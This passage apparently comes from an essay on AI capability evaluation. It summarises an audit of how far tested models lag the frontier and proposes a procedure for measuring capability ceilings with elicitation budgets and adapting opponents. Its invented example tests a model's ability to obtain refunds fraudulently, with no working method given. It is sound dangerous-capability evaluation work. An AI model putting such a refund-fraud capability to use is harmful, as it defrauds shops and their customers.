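Most academic evaluations don't fall under any of these rules. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how papers test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. From 112,303 records, they kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model. They could measure the tested model's distance from the frontier (the strongest model available at the time) in 12,668 of these, and retrieved the full text of 4,766.

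They measured this distance on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-5, released in August 2025, sets the 150-point mark. Only differences between scores are meaningful. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, and a new generation of the same kind of model typically adds about 12 points. For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor calculated

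gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model the paper tested

Most papers don't give a test date. For those, the audit used an assumed date of 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. For example, if a paper from March 2026 tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave no date, the assumed test date would be in September 2025. If GPT-5 was then the best model available, the gap would be 150 − 142 = 8 points.

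The first version of the audit, from May 2026, reported a median gap of 10.85 points, and a September revision lowered it to 10.45. The typical paper therefore tested a model almost a full generation behind the best one available. The gap may be even larger by the time people read the paper, because the frontier keeps moving while it awaits publication. The average gap between the tested models and the frontier in the month of publication grew from 7.6 points in April 2023 to 22.5 in April 2026.

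The 10.45 figure depends heavily on assumed test dates, which the audit used for more than 90% of the papers it scored. Among papers that report test dates, the median gap is 3.52 points. This gap may be smaller because authors who report dates also choose newer models, or because the 180-day rule places many of the other tests too late and compares them with a frontier that didn't exist yet. There is good evidence of a lag, but its size at the time of testing is uncertain.

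How the audit classified papers that name only "ChatGPT" matters less. It counted them as tests of GPT-3.5, and guessing the model from the date instead gave a median gap of 9.0.

The gap also reflects only which model the researchers chose, so a paper with a gap of zero could still have used a poor prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore checked how much the full texts disclosed about the setup. Of 524 papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 111 stated whether it was on. Only 18% of full texts gave a test date. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of about the model tested.

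Testing an old model can be reasonable, but a result for one model with one setup doesn't show what AI in general can't do. The audit proposes a 13-item reporting checklist to prevent this overgeneralization, though it didn't rerun any experiments to see whether a newer model would have done better. The checklist includes the model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold and prompts. In S(m, e, r), these details would specify m and much of e, but a task that involves other people also needs a description of r.

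### A procedure

An evaluator who wants a usable ceiling could proceed as follows, after writing down what counts as success:

1. Fix the system version. Record the exact model, the test dates and whether safeguards are on. If the developer updates the model halfway through, report the two versions separately.
2. Set the elicitation budget and a stopping rule. The budget covers staff time as well as tokens. The stopping rule might end the search after four weeks, or sooner if a week's work adds less than 2 points. Choose it in advance, because an evaluator who stops once the score looks reassuring will tend to report reassuring scores.
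3. List the response set and the order of moves. Say who the others are, what they know, what they can do and whether they remember earlier attempts. Also say who commits to a plan first.
4. If the task has opponents, include at least one who adapts. Let this opponent study the finished system, then test the two on new cases. Tune the system separately for each kind of opponent, so that a scaffold chosen for trusting people doesn't determine the result against suspicious ones.
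5. Report a table or curve with uncertainty. Give the result for each combination of budget and response, the number of attempts, and how many separate tasks and people they involved.

The fourth step has an equivalent for cooperative tasks, which is to include a partner the system has never met.

### An invented report

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its model can get refunds that a customer isn't owed. One attempt covers all the messages about one order, and it succeeds if the shop pays the refund.

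At the low budget, testers spend two days writing prompts, and the model may use 200,000 tokens per attempt. At the high budget, they spend up to four weeks on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and the model may use 5 million tokens.

With no opposition, software pays any claim that fits the shop's written policy, and nobody checks whether the claim is true. With typical opposition, experienced clerks follow their usual procedures. In both cases, the shop sets its policy first and the model can read it. With adapting opposition, the system is fixed first, and a fraud team studies 500 of its claims before designing new checks.

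Each cell of the table comes from 400 attempts and includes a 95% margin of error:

| Elicitation | No opposition | Typical opposition | Adapting opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget | 40% ± 5 | 25% ± 4 | 10% ± 3 |
| High budget | 70% ± 4 | 45% ± 5 | 12% ± 3 |

For a success rate p and n independent attempts, the margin is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p at 0.45 and n at 400, this gives 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. The margin is too small if the same people appear repeatedly, because a trusting clerk will probably approve many claims. If each clerk handles m attempts and the correlation between outcomes with the same clerk is ρ, the attempts are worth only about

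n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 clerks handling 20 attempts each and a correlation of 0.1, the 400 attempts are worth about 138, and the margin grows from 5 points to 8. Starace handled a similar problem by drawing random samples of whole questions, so that the three attempts at each question stayed together.

In the invented results, the larger budget adds 30 points with no opposition, 20 with typical opposition and 2 with adapting opposition. The 95% interval for the 2-point gain is about −2 to +6 points, so the larger budget may not have helped against the fraud team.

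The high-budget scores are still lower-bound estimates of the system's ceiling. If the unopposed score had been 64% at half the token limit, for example, it would still have been rising when the tokens ran out. The 12% also depends on the one fraud team that all those attempts faced. The score's margin of error covers only results against that team, and a better team might hold the same system to 5%.

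### Which cell for which decision?

The developer should base its release decision mainly on the 70%, because fraudsters can look for shops where nobody checks and the most determined will invest in elicitation. If its policy calls for extra precautions above 50%, a report with only the first row would suggest that the model needs no extra precautions, because no result at the low budget reaches 50%.

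An insurer that wants to predict losses needs the typical column and an estimate of how much effort fraudsters make. If 80% of attempts resemble the low-budget tests and 20% resemble the high-budget ones, the expected success rate is

0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% = 29%

The insurer would also have to estimate how many people will try, which the table can't provide.

A shop deciding whether to hire a fraud investigator should compare the last two columns. Suppose it receives 1,000 false claims a year, worth $60 each. Against high-budget fraudsters, an investigator as good as the test team would cut the success rate from 45% to 12% and save $19,800 a year. Against low-budget fraudsters, the same investigator would cut it from 25% to 10% and save only $9,000. An investigator who costs $15,000 a year is worth hiring against high-budget fraudsters but not against low-budget ones. The shop would also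 need reason to believe that its investigator could match the test team.

A company that wants to know what its negotiating agent can reliably achieve would look at the adapting column of a similar table. As with the game-playing programs, that result is only an upper estimate of what the agent's strategy guarantees.

If an evaluation published only the 40% from the first cell, that figure would mislead some of these readers. It happens to be close to the 45% for a well-elicited model facing typical clerks, because weak elicitation lowers it about as much as the missing opposition raises it. But it is 30 points too low for the release decision and 28 points too high for a shop with a good fraud team. Readers couldn't correct it without knowing what budget and opposition produced it.

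### The cost of filling the table

Running six cells costs much more than running one. Gringras and Salahshoor report that a leading reasoning model at high effort can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company. Human opponents can cost even more than the computation. In the invented report, the 1,200 high-budget attempts would cost $6,000 at $5 each, and the clerks and investigators would need 400 hours to handle their 1,600 claims at 15 minutes each.

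This is a good reason not to demand every cell from every evaluator. A developer deciding whether to release a model can start with the high-budget, unopposed cell. If the model succeeds 2% of the time there after a serious effort, testing it against clerks would add little, since opposition rarely helps an attacker. If it succeeds 70% of the time, the developer already has grounds for precautions. Shops and insurers have more use for the other columns and could share the cost of testing them.

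Smaller samples can also be enough. With 100 attempts per cell instead of 400, the margins double, but 45% ± 10 is still clearly different from 12% ± 6. The European Code also allows lighter tests during development and reuse of earlier assessments that still apply.

University researchers may be unable to afford the leading models, so Gringras and Salahshoor want funders to pay for access. In the meantime, researchers can limit their conclusions to the model and setup they tested, which costs nothing.

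### Comparing one report with another

If every model gets its own scaffold and every opponent adapts to the model it faces, two scores of 45% may not be comparable. One model might have faced a better fraud team or had more skilled engineers working on its prompts. This is a strong objection to such evaluations for anyone tracking progress or choosing between products.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by adding a standard test in which every model gets the same scaffold, budget and frozen opponents. The standard score makes models comparable, while the tuned score is a better estimate of the ceiling. The evaluator can also test each new model against last year's fraud team.

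Adapting opponents are hard to standardise, so some differences will remain. Reports can at least state how long the opponent practised and how much it improved. A score against a team that studied 500 claims and then stopped finding new weaknesses deserves more weight than one against a team that studied 20.

### Publishing results without the recipe

A complete report on dangerous capabilities could help people misuse them. Publishing the exact prompts and scaffold behind the 70% would let fraudsters match the high-budget result without four weeks of work. Publishing the fraud team's checks would help fraudsters avoid detection. The consequences could be far worse if the report covered weapons or cyberattacks.

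To use the table, most readers need only the model version, the budget size, the general kinds of technique, the response set and the results. Regulators and independent reviewers can check the rest privately. Under the European Commission's Code, the AI Office receives the detailed model report under confidentiality rules. Anthropic plans to publish its risk reports with redactions and aims to have outside experts review them.

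Redaction makes it easier for a developer to hide a weak test or an embarrassing result, so the public version should state what kind of information is missing and who has checked it. The Code also gives some protection to independent evaluators who test models after release. A developer may not block or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 working days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

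An evaluator can also publish a hash of each withheld file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. Gringras and Salahshoor list hashes for some of the prompts they used to extract information from papers. If a fraud evaluator did the same with its private prompts and scaffold, a reviewer could later check those files against the published hashes, and fraudsters would learn nothing useful from the hashes.
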